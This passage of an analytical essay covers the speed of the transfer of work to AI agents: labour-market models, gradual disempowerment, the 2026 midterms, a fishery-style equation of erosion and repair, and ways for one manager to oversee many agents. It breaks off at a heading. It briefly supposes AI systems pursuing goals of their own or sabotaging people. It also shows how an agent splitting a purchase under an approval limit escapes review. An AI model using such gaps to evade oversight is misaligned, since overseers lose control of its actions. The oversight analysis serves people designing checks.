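U is the share of people who have lost their jobs and are retraining, L is the share with jobs that AI can't do, and D is the share who have left the workforce for good. People who are retraining find new work at a rate ρ and give up at a rate μ. The rate at which they give up depends on how crowded the system is and how well the remaining jobs pay:

μ = μ₀ + α₁q − α₂w, or zero if this is negative

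The crowding measure q is Φ/(ρU), the number of people losing their jobs divided by the number finishing retraining. The wage in the remaining jobs is w. The constant μ₀ is a baseline rate of giving up, while α₁ and α₂ set how strongly people respond to crowding and pay. The wage itself depends on how many people have moved into the remaining jobs:

w = w₀[(1 − ī)/L]^(1/σ)

Here, w₀ is the starting wage and 1 − ī is the share of people who had these jobs at the start. A higher σ means employers can absorb extra workers with a smaller cut in pay. As retrained people compete for the same jobs, pay falls, and more of those still retraining decide it isn't worth it.

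The model has four main results.

1. Unemployment rises and then falls, and faster adoption makes the peak higher. The peak is also higher if AI takes over more work, and lower if retraining works better.
2. Faster adoption drives more people out of the workforce permanently. In a simulation with ī = 0.35, 93.2% of people stay in the workforce when κ = 0.15, but only 85.3% do when κ = 1.
3. Faster adoption pushes wages in the remaining jobs down further at first but leaves them higher in the end, because so many potential workers have left. In the simulation they end up 15% below their starting level with fast adoption and 20% below it with slow adoption. It takes about 33 years for wages in the fast economy to overtake those in the slow one.
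4. There is a single best speed for society, and firms exceed it. In the simulation the best speed is κ = 0.36, which means about 12 years from 10% to 90% adoption.

To find the best speed, Levy Yeyati adds up the benefits and costs over all future years and looks for the κ that makes the total, W, as large as possible:

W = ∫ e^(−βt)(Y − χ₁U − χ₂D) dt

Y is the economy's output, χ₁ is the cost to society of each unemployed person, χ₂ is the cost of each person who has left the workforce, and β discounts later years. Faster adoption brings the extra output sooner, but the gain is limited because the final amount of automation is fixed. It also concentrates job losses into a shorter period, and more people leave the workforce. Beyond some speed, the extra harm outweighs the extra output.

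The 12-year figure is illustrative because it depends on the simulation's assumption that leaving the workforce is five times as bad as unemployment. After a century, workers in the fast economy have earned only 0.7% less in total than those in the slow one, so lost pay alone is a weak reason to slow down. The wage equation also leaves out any demand for human work that AI creates by making the economy richer. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this omission makes the case for slowing down look stronger than it is.

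### Putting a limit on retraining

The model also has a problem with the queue itself. The number of people who finish retraining each year is ρU, which grows with the queue and never reaches a limit. For a given number of job losses, a longer queue even makes the system look less crowded, because it lowers q. A rewritten version from November, *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), corrects this by giving the number who finish each year, M, a ceiling of Z:

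M = Z(1 − e^(−ρ₀U/Z))

When the queue is short, each person finishes at the normal rate, ρ₀. As the queue grows, the total finishing rate approaches Z, so each person's chance of finishing falls.

The new version compares a transition that takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption with one that takes 4.4 years. The share of people who lose their jobs and then leave the workforce for good is 8% in the slower transition and 26% in the faster one. Levy Yeyati set up the model to reproduce the 8%, using data on people who had lost their jobs, while the 26% is the model's prediction.

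Faster adoption also brings benefits sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster transition is better overall if AI eventually raises labour productivity by more than 7.2%. This calculation counts some value for the free time of people who stop working. If only market output counts, the gain has to be at least 12%.

A rough estimate suggests that AI could fall on either side of these thresholds. The November figures imply that AI eventually takes over about 35% of work. If labour costs are 60% of output and agents do this work 30% more cheaply than people, output rises by about 6%, and the slower transition is better. If agents do it 60% more cheaply, output rises by nearly 13%, and the faster transition is better by both measures. So a country could rightly choose the faster transition even though it pushes three times as many people out of the workforce. Most of the people who gain would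 not be those who lose their jobs, and the calculation gives no extra weight to those who lose.

Slowing down also helps less when retraining is very scarce than when it is moderately scarce. As Levy Yeyati reduces the number of training places, the productivity gain needed to justify the faster transition rises from 3.4% to 9%, then falls to 7.6%. With so few places, many people give up even in the slow transition, so slowing down prevents less harm.

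In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) assumes that older workers are less likely to finish retraining and more likely to give up. If so, a country with an ageing workforce would lose more people at the same speed of transfer, even if its retraining system stayed unchanged.

### Why firms move too fast

A firm that replaces its timber buyers with an AI agent compares what it saves on wages with what the agent costs. It has no reason to consider that its former buyers will join the retraining queue and make everyone else wait longer. Levy Yeyati names two other harms that firms ignore. Some people never return to work, and those who do push down the pay of people already in the remaining jobs.

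The November version estimates that one extra job loss at the peak of the slower transition, by crowding the queue, costs the other people in it 1.29 years of average earnings. For a job loss five years later, the cost falls to 0.46 years, partly because the queue has changed and partly because the calculation gives later losses less weight. If average earnings are $60,000 a year, cutting a job at the peak instead of five years later costs other people about $50,000. A firm that would gain $20,000 by cutting the job early will do so, although other people lose more than twice as much. The calculation holds wages in the remaining jobs fixed, so it leaves out any harm from lower pay.

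In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate too much for a different reason. When a firm replaces workers, it bears only a small part of the resulting loss in sales. The model covers how much firms automate, not how quickly, but a retraining queue would make the problem worse. In their example, replacing a worker who earns $100 costs the industry $35 in sales, assuming new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the lost pay. If people were stuck in a queue and nothing replaced their pay, the industry would lose $50. With very many firms, the industry would then automate three and a half times as much as would maximize its combined profits, instead of twice as much.

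Levy Yeyati compares rapid AI adoption to Henry Ford's switch to a moving assembly line at his Highland Park factory in 1913–14. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but annual staff turnover reached 370%, and Ford more than doubled wages in response. This supports the idea that a sudden reorganisation can be hard on workers. But the high turnover suggests that Ford's workers could find other jobs, so the case isn't a good example of a retraining queue.

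More retraining capacity raises the best speed for the transition. In the fast country from the worked example, doubling training places from 3% to 6% of the workforce a year would cut the longest queue from 15.5% of the workforce to 3.5%, and the longest wait from about five years to seven months. To avoid a queue entirely, the country would need to spread the middle of the transition over about 15 years with the original number of places, but only about seven with twice as many. Levy Yeyati therefore sees retraining and rapid adoption as complements, and thinks countries should build up their training systems before job losses peak.

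Retraining helps only if there is work to retrain for. In an extension of the February model, firms create new kinds of work for people, at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast they adopt AI. If they create it quickly, wages fall less, fewer people give up, and the best speed of adoption is higher. But if there are only a few new jobs, creating them immediately still leaves too many people competing for the jobs that remain.

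### A race between automation and investment

Levy Yeyati's model assumes that AI stops after taking over a fixed share of work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens to wages if AI keeps taking over more work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task a person can.

In their model, automating a task has two opposite effects on wages. Suppose agents take over design and purchasing at a furniture factory. The factory can now make more chairs, so it needs more assemblers, which raises their pay. But the former designers and buyers also look for assembly jobs, which lowers assemblers' pay. At first the increase in output has the larger effect, and wages rise. Later, so many people compete for the few remaining tasks that wages fall.

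Investment can keep wages rising for longer, because more machines and computers mean more output and more demand for the work only people can do. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If firms automate tasks faster than the economy can build machines to do them, labour stops being scarce and wages collapse.

The settings in their simulations give a sense of how much speed could matter. Suppose AI takes over a constant percentage of the tasks that only people can still do each year, so that it approaches doing everything but never gets there.

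| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

AI ends up doing almost all the work in every row, but wages grow forever in some and collapse in others. The thresholds are illustrative, because they come from a model in which a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. Still, this is the clearest case in which speed alone permanently changes what happens to workers. Faster automation is better for them up to a point, so the slowest transfer is not the safest.

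Workers can also lose economic importance, and so become relatively disempowered, while their wages rise. At 15% a year, wages grow by 6% while the economy grows by 18%, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Suh state that this share would approach one, but that contradicts their own growth rates.

Speed matters much less if AI eventually does everything, because a slower transition delays the collapse in wages but doesn't prevent it. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after five. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years.

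A government could prevent the collapse by holding automation back. In the 20-year case, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start holding it back in year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the country would eventually give up nearly all the output it could have had. This policy also reduces the size of the transfer, because it permanently keeps some work for people that AI could do, so its benefits are not evidence that a slower transfer of the same size is better.

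In another simulation, fast automation lowers wages only temporarily. AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but many others are much harder to automate. Wages collapse because the economy doesn't yet have enough machines, then recover around the ninth year as investment catches up. This could happen if agents quickly learned to do most office work but struggled with physical work. The collapse could still be a disaster for someone who lost a home or retired during it.

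These results depend on what else is scarce. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to the scenario where AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks a year. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. But if AI also speeds up research, new technology can start wages growing again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so their work doesn't show whether a slow pace would protect wages forever.

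### Would slower progress help?

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, are less convinced that slower technological progress is better. They studied the automation of routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and factory work, from 1986. By 2007, the wages of people who held these jobs in 1985 had grown 16% less than those of similar workers. Their model reproduces this gap when just 2.7% of workers in the automated jobs move to other work each year. They estimate that automation left these workers 1–3% worse off over the long run and made everyone else about 8% better off.

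If the technology had improved half as fast but reached the same final level, people as a whole would have been 0.42% worse off. Workers in routine jobs would have had more time to move, but everyone would have waited longer for cheaper goods and higher productivity.

Lehr and Restrepo recommend slowing the use of automation with a temporary tax. In their most cautious estimate, the tax starts at about 7% and falls to 2.5% by 2010. A small tax mainly deters automation that would barely save firms money, and it raises revenue that the government can share out, whereas slower technological progress makes all automation more expensive and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo find that with the best possible tax in place, faster progress always makes people better off overall, because the government can still slow firms' adoption of the new technology.

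Lehr and Restrepo's findings seem to contradict Levy Yeyati's because the two models differ on whether people recover. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, nobody leaves the workforce for good, and workers in automated jobs eventually move to better-paid ones. If that is right, the harm from speed is temporary and a tax can reduce it. In Levy Yeyati's model, some people never return to the workforce, so there is more to gain from going slower.

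The studies also cover different speeds. The automation of routine jobs took about two decades, and slowing it further might not have been worthwhile. Levy Yeyati's fast transition takes less than five years. So a 20-year transition could be slow enough even if a five-year one is too fast. If AI agents spread through the economy in a few years, the experience of American clerks and factory workers since the 1980s probably understates the harm.

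Colombia's trade reform is a closer parallel to a sudden change. In 1990, the country began removing its very high barriers to imports, and it finished most of the job within two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level after ten years. The rapid cut would have made sense if about 20% of the affected workers could move to new jobs each year, but the evidence suggests that only about 3% could. A rapid transition can therefore be a mistake even when the end result is good.

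### Lasting harm to workers and lasting harm to humanity

In Levy Yeyati's model, a permanent loss means that someone who leaves the workforce never returns. The February simulation runs for a hundred years, and the fast economy still has only 85.3% of people in the workforce at the end. In a real population, almost everyone who left the workforce during the transition would have died by then, and their children and grandchildren could have found work. The gap lasts because the model has no new generations. Fast adoption could ruin the rest of many people's working lives, but that by itself would not permanently reduce humanity's potential.

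The harm would last longer only if something passed it on to later generations. If a country stopped training people to run its power grid, for example, the next generation would have nobody to learn from. A wage collapse like the ones in Korinek and Suh's model could also last for generations. Both are possible, but a long retraining queue would not necessarily cause either.

These models also largely leave out political power. None includes a government that might stop listening to its citizens, or an army that might replace its soldiers. Korinek and Suh's main model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the machines, so even a collapse in wages leaves the household rich. In reality, such a collapse would shift income and influence towards the people who own AI.

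In Levy Yeyati's model, AI takes over at most 40% of work (ī = 0.4), so employers and governments still need human workers however fast the transfer happens. People therefore keep most of the economic importance that protects them today. This rules out the economy that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, in which institutions hardly need people. The model also leaves out decisions that pass to AI agents without anyone losing a job, because these create no retraining queue.

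Levy Yeyati's model fixes the final amount of automation in advance, so it can isolate the effect of speed but can't be used to test whether speed changes how much people hand over. In Colombia, the government first planned to open up trade gradually, but it moved faster partly because it feared that a slow reform would give opponents time to stop it.

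## Would a slow transfer give people time to stop it?

A slow transfer of influence to AI agents might give people time to stop it, as Colombia's government feared a slow trade reform would. A sudden AI takeover could be over before people understood it, but people who lose influence over several decades can see what is happening, organise, and elect governments that will reverse the loss.

A slow transfer would help only if people noticed they were losing control, agreed that it mattered, and could still reverse it by then.

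### The case for dealing with it later

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would give people more warning than a deliberate seizure of power. If an AI system or a small group set out to seize power, others might realise too late, and whoever was seizing power would resist any response. If disempowerment was gradual, people would understand the problem far better once it had begun, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it, as long as the AI wasn't sabotaging them. They would also have a strong reason to act if everybody was losing influence. Davidson takes this as a reason to leave most of the work on the problem until later.

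A government that writes rules for AI agents in 2036 will have ten more years of evidence than one that writes them now. But that evidence will help only if people can still act on it. To do so, they may need trained staff, independent officials or the power to strike, and they could lose all of these while they wait.

Davidson also sketched a world in which his argument fails. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and people get ahead by using AI systems that sometimes pursue worthless goals of their own. Because people like to think well of what they do, they come to believe this is fine. They choose AI systems that play down the danger, and they take warnings as an attack on their status. A minority sees the problem and keeps some control by investing its money, but that minority shrinks. People in this world have plenty of time and good scientific evidence, but most don't want to hear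 the evidence. Davidson found this version of the threat more convincing than he had expected.

### As slow as electricity

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the transfer will take decades even if AI improves quickly. Companies must turn a new AI method into products, and other companies must then reorganise their work around those products. Electric power, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

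Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Users have good reason to be careful with newer ones. For example, a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic did well in early tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

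Slow adoption gives markets and regulators time to correct mistakes. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, which had moved faster, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to do serious damage, including job losses, concentrated power and weaker democracies, but think these harms are unlikely to be existential.

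The evidence so far fits their view of adoption, since AI's ability has grown much faster than its use. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Capable AI agents might do much of the work of reorganising a company around themselves, which electricity could not do for factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a case where slow change didn't lead to correction. Critics blame the algorithms that choose what people see on social media for many social problems, yet regulators have been slow to act. When a self-driving car crashes, people know whose car it was, and the company's reputation suffers at once. A social problem is much harder to trace to one company's algorithm, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do.

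Losing influence is more like the social media case than the car crash. If thousands of firms hand their budgets to agents and nobody listens to a town any more, the town has no defective product to complain about. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although automated armies and police could do more than automated offices to free governments from depending on their citizens. Their case is therefore strongest for accidents and much weaker for a loss of influence. They also don't think time is enough by itself. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that governments must invest heavily in making society more resilient or resort later to more burdensome and less effective measures.

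### What gradual scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that people would let a slow loss of influence continue unchecked. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which describes how small harms from AI could add up to the collapse of civilisation. He argues that both include only feedback that speeds a change up. For example, a firm automates, earns more, and uses the money to lobby for looser rules that let it automate further. He says they leave out feedback that slows a change down, as when workers who have lost their jobs elect a government that taxes automation.

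Jedlička expects serious conflict. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who had lost jobs or freedom could organise against them. Many of those losing their jobs are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers who lost their jobs in the past. Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt AI companies' training data.

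Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party can directly control how companies use AI. The United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore thinks a mixture of outcomes is more likely than a single worldwide slide into powerlessness.

People who expect to lose their influence to AI may also act in time to keep it, so predicting the loss could help prevent it. Other predictions help cause what they predict, as when a bank fails because customers expected it to and rushed to withdraw their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that happens before very advanced AI exists, because people expect that AI, and that changes how it develops.

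The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that researchers still need to find out when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but argue that police with advanced AI could stop both before they started. A fairer criticism is that accounts of gradual scenarios mention resistance but say too little about whether it might succeed.

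Jedlička doesn't claim that a slow transfer would give people time to stop it. A government that crushed a revolt might hold on to power for decades longer. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Resistance makes the future harder to predict, which is some comfort if the default outcome is bad, but it doesn't make the future safe.

### From machine-breakers to the midterms

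Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Both groups saw a threat to their work and organised against it, even though few of them could vote. To that extent, gradual mechanisation gave people time to respond.

The Luddites lost after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made breaking machines punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. Later generations of workers won better pay, legal unions and the vote, but they did so while factories needed them. A movement against AI agents might not get a second chance if it lost at first and employers then stopped needing its members.

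People in democracies can resist more safely by voting, and many Americans did so in the midterm elections of November 2026. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding such companies to account (*The AI Election*, 2026). From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech". Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres. Democrats with hard-line policies on data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

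The AI industry's money didn't prevent this. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reported during the primaries that Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign group, had raised more than $50 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by such groups then lost. The losing candidate in South Carolina's Senate race had received $4.5 million from the industry, and her opponent's advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories.

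AI's effect on the national result is less clear. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election had records in favour of rapid AI adoption. This is weak evidence of an effect, because Republicans did badly in general and most of them supported data centres. Mills reported that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a panel about a survey in which only 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote, the lowest figure for any issue. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

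The elections are good evidence that the public is not passive. Opposition grew from almost nothing within one election cycle, and it beat well-funded rivals where voters could decide the matter directly.

However, voters mostly opposed data centres, which they could see. These huge buildings may push up their neighbours' electricity bills, and seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they didn't want one in their community. None of the 41 contests was about whether a company should let an agent draw up its budget. Blocking data centres would make computing power scarcer and so slow the transfer to agents, but only if developers couldn't build them elsewhere.

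Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same panel that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. That comes close to describing gradual disempowerment. The problem is difficult for a legislature because restoring a sense of control is harder than banning a building.

### Small harms that add up

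People might never resist a slow loss of influence if no single step was bad enough to provoke them. Suppose they lose 2% of their remaining influence each year. Few would protest a 2% loss, and most would adjust to each loss before the next. After 34 years, they would have lost about half of their original influence.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A "decisive" risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient, until something sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this second kind to a frog in slowly heating water. The disruptions spread to connected parts of society and combine there. As the damage builds up, society becomes worse at correcting it, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability.

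Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake news and videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. People have got used to each of these problems. Then AI-driven cyberattacks black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments can't work together because their citizens no longer believe what they are told. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a society not already weakened by the earlier problems might have survived the blackouts.

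Kasirzadeh's account differs from Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which people can lose all their influence without a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on hostile groups such as cyberattackers, whereas they themselves worry about companies pursuing profit in the usual way. The most important idea here is that accumulated damage can weaken a society's ability to repair itself, which can happen without a cyberattack or a crash.

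Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so trouble spreads much faster, as COVID-19 did. This supports the claim that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent, since economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic. Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many small harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that governments should watch for warning signs, but she does not say where the dangerous thresholds are.

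The 2010 Flash Crash shows how a slow change can lead to a sudden failure. Financial firms spent years moving to automated high-speed trading. Then, on 6 May, American share prices collapsed and rebounded within half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats this as a precedent for a gradual loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same event as an example of successful correction, because regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

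Both readings are reasonable. The crash did no lasting harm, and the new rules let people pause automated trading. But regulators made automated trading safer without returning it to people. A society could respond well to every accident and still keep losing influence between accidents.

### What makes a loss hard to undo

Lost skills are the clearest reason a slow transfer might be hard to reverse. Suppose two countries each have power grid operators spread evenly across a 40-year career. The first country replaces all its operators with AI agents at once and regrets it ten years later. Three-quarters of the former operators are still of working age, so the country can call them back, even if they are out of practice. The second country replaces each operator with an agent when they retire. Its transfer takes 40 years, and by the end nobody of working age has run the grid.

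The second country had much longer to reverse the transfer. For most of the 40 years, it could have kept a human-run grid cheaply by having the remaining operators train new ones. But nobody lost a job, so nobody had much reason to strike or vote against the change. The first country's operators would have protested immediately. Slow transfers may therefore be the easiest to stop but the least likely to provoke resistance. The shortfall in American white-collar jobs fits this pattern, since it comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

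The transfer is also harder to reverse because people depend on each other's choices. If all of a furniture maker's suppliers sell timber through agents, a human buyer who phones them may find nobody to talk to. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the legal system, which most people can't use without a lawyer. A firm that wants to return to human buyers would have to persuade its suppliers to bring back human sellers.

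Jedlička describes how such arrangements become fixed even when better ones are available. British railway companies once built tracks of different widths, and Parliament chose a standard width in 1846. Britain's railways still mostly use it, because changing it would mean replacing the track and the trains together. A rule that companies adopt for their agents in the next few years could last in the same way. A lasting rule can also protect people if it keeps them able to step in.

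People who profit from a change will defend it. Suppose a new rule that lets companies hand more decisions to agents is worth $1 million to each of ten firms and costs a million people $20 each. The public loses twice as much as the firms gain, but each firm can afford a lobbyist, while few people would give up an afternoon to save $20. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in a single quarter, and that the chipmaker Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 a year earlier. These are small sums for such large companies, which could spend far more if the rules began to threaten their business.

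The midterms suggest that money loses some of its advantage once an issue is debated publicly. This doesn't apply to lobbying over a technical rule that few voters have heard of, and most rules about what an agent may decide would be technical.

Finally, people may need longer to learn how to handle a new harm than AI takes to produce the next one. Kulveit and colleagues use the term cultural "antibodies" for the habits and knowledge that protect people from harmful ideas and technologies. Over a few decades, societies learned to cope with spam and became more aware of online radicalisation and social media addiction. AI could bring much subtler versions of these harms, such as very persuasive propaganda bots and charming artificial partners.

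### A model of erosion and repair

A simple equation borrowed from fishery mathematics can illustrate how the two sides of the argument combine. Its numbers are not estimates.

A fleet catches the same amount of fish from a lake every year. The stock grows slowly when only a few fish are left to breed or when the lake is nearly full, and fastest when the lake is half full. If the fleet catches less than this maximum growth, the stock can settle at a lower level. If it catches more, the fish eventually disappear, even if that takes a very long time.

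Human influence might behave in a similar way:

dh/dt = −e + r·h(1 − h)

Here h is human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, like Sienicki and Sienicki's H, and t is time in years. The erosion e is how much influence people lose each year as work and decisions pass to agents. The repair capacity r sets how quickly people and institutions can restore what they have lost. Repair depends on h because people need some influence to regain more. For example, a union can't win a strike if employers don't need its members. Repair also depends on 1 − h because people who have lost little influence have little to regain. It is fastest at h = 0.5, where it restores r/4 a year.

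The table shows four imaginary societies that all start with full influence.

| Erosion a year (e) | Repair capacity (r) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.2 | Influence settles near 0.82 |
| 0.06 | 0.2 | Influence reaches zero after about 51 years |
| 0.12 | 0.6 | Influence settles near 0.72 |
| 0.015 | 0.04 | Influence reaches zero after about 135 years |

With r = 0.2, people can restore at most 0.05 a year. They can withstand erosion of 0.03 indefinitely, but erosion of 0.06 always exceeds what they can repair. In the table, the society with the fastest erosion keeps most of its influence because it also repairs damage quickly, while the society with the slowest erosion loses all of its influence. The speed of erosion therefore matters only relative to repair capacity, much as the speed of job losses mattered relative to the number of training places.

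At e = 0.06, influence falls from 1 to 0.6 in about 16 years, then takes another 19 years to reach 0.4. Repair weakens again as influence falls further, and the last 0.2 disappears in about five years. Around the halfway point, influence drops by only 0.01 a year, so people might well mistake the slowdown for a sign that their institutions had adapted.

A slower decline can be just as final. Influence settles at about 0.57 if erosion is 0.049, but if erosion is 0.051, it declines for about 200 years and reaches zero. For several decades, people would have trouble telling which of these two paths their society was on.

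The starting point also matters. With erosion at e = 0.03, a society that has less than about 0.18 of its influence left can't repair damage fast enough to recover. Influence that starts at 0.20 climbs back to 0.82, but influence that starts at 0.15 falls to zero in about 12 years. A war or financial crisis could push a society below the tipping point of about 0.18.

This gives a more exact version of Kasirzadeh's claim that small harms make society less resilient. At an erosion rate of e = 0.03, influence settles 0.63 above the tipping point. If erosion rises to 0.045, influence settles at 0.66 and the tipping point rises to 0.34, so the gap shrinks to 0.32. People have lost only a fifth of the influence they had at the lower rate, but a shock half as large would now push them below the tipping point.

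The equation also shows when it would be safe to wait, as Davidson suggests. The society with erosion of 0.06 can save itself by halving that rate at any time in the first 47 years, provided people's repair capacity stays at 0.2. If they have lost so many skills by the time they act that this capacity has fallen to 0.1, they can restore at most 0.025 a year. That is less than the halved erosion of 0.03, so halving the rate no longer saves them.

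AI could instead increase repair, for example by helping voters understand a complicated law or regulators find abuses. But if AI doubled both erosion and repair, society would reach the same outcome in half the time. For Davidson's hope to come true, AI has to increase repair more than it increases erosion.

The equation leaves out a lot. Like H, h has no agreed scale and doesn't show who holds the influence. Erosion and repair would also change over time. A public backlash like the one in the midterms might suddenly reduce erosion, and a failed revolt might destroy much of a society's capacity for repair.

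The equation also assumes that influence never returns once it reaches zero, so it doesn't prove that a real loss would be permanent. People can restock an empty lake with fish from another, and a country that had kept its human-run institutions might similarly help people elsewhere rebuild theirs. This makes the differences between countries that Jedlička describes especially important. That help would not come if people had lost their influence in every country, or if the most automated countries were strong enough to keep the others out.

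## Does keeping a human in charge of the agents preserve control?

An obvious way to keep outsourcing reversible is to put a person in charge of the agents before anything goes wrong. This works only if the person can control the agents in practice, and doesn't just have the right to decide on paper.

Suppose a manager supervises the furniture maker's timber-buying agents. To have effective control, she needs five things.

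1. She can see what the agents do. If they agree a price with a supplier's agent and keep no record, she has nothing to check.
2. She understands what she sees. A complete list of orders won't help her if she can't tell why the agents dropped a supplier.
3. She has time to act. She can cancel an order for timber that is still in the supplier's yard, but not for timber the factory has already cut.
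4. She can stop the agents, which takes authority as well as a password, because her boss may want them to carry on.
5. The firm can manage without the agents afterwards. If it can't, stopping them also stops the factory.

### Fourteen seconds per action

Suppose the manager oversees 50 agents, and each takes 40 consequential actions a day, such as placing an order or changing a delivery date. If she spends an eight-hour day only reviewing these 2,000 actions, she has about 14 seconds for each. Reading the agent's reasons and comparing a few prices might take three minutes, so she could properly check 160 actions a day, or 8%. The firm would need 13 people to check every action this way, and it bought the agents partly to avoid employing that many.

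She could spend her day in three ways.

| Method | What she checks | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | All 2,000, for 14 seconds each | Mistakes that take longer to spot |
| Check a random sample | 160, for three minutes each | Most one-off mistakes |
| Set limits in advance | 100 that cross a limit and 60 others, for three minutes each | Harm that stays within the limits |

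Approving every action finds more mistakes than sampling only if a 14-second look catches more than 8% of the mistakes a three-minute check would catch. The short look probably catches enough if the usual mistake is an extra zero on an order, but probably not if it is choosing a supplier close to bankruptcy. Approval has the advantage of coming before the action, but it leaves the agents idle whenever the person approving is asleep, and competition gives the firm a reason to drop it.

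Sampling works well for finding common faults. If the agents make a serious mistake in 1% of their actions, a day's sample has about an 80% chance of including one, and she will almost certainly see one within a week. But she has a 92% chance of missing a single disastrous order. Even if her sample includes it, the timber may already be on its way by the time she reviews the order.

With limits, the agents act alone until an action needs her approval, for example spending more than $10,000 or signing with a new supplier. If 5% of actions cross a limit, she can check those 100 in five hours and spend the other three hours sampling the rest. If 10% cross one, the checks would take ten hours, so the firm would have to hire someone else or loosen the limits. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026), which advises heads of security, compares an AI system to a very new junior colleague.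 It similarly suggests deciding when the system should stop and check with a person, and what it should show them.

Limits seem to be the best use of one person's time, because they direct her attention to the actions that could do the most damage. But they cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. An agent that splits a $30,000 timber purchase into four orders of $7,500 never has to ask for approval, even if it did so for an innocent reason such as a lack of storage space. A cap on total daily spending would catch that, but not a gradual shift towards one supplier that leaves the firm unable to buy from anyone else.

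### Code review at one company

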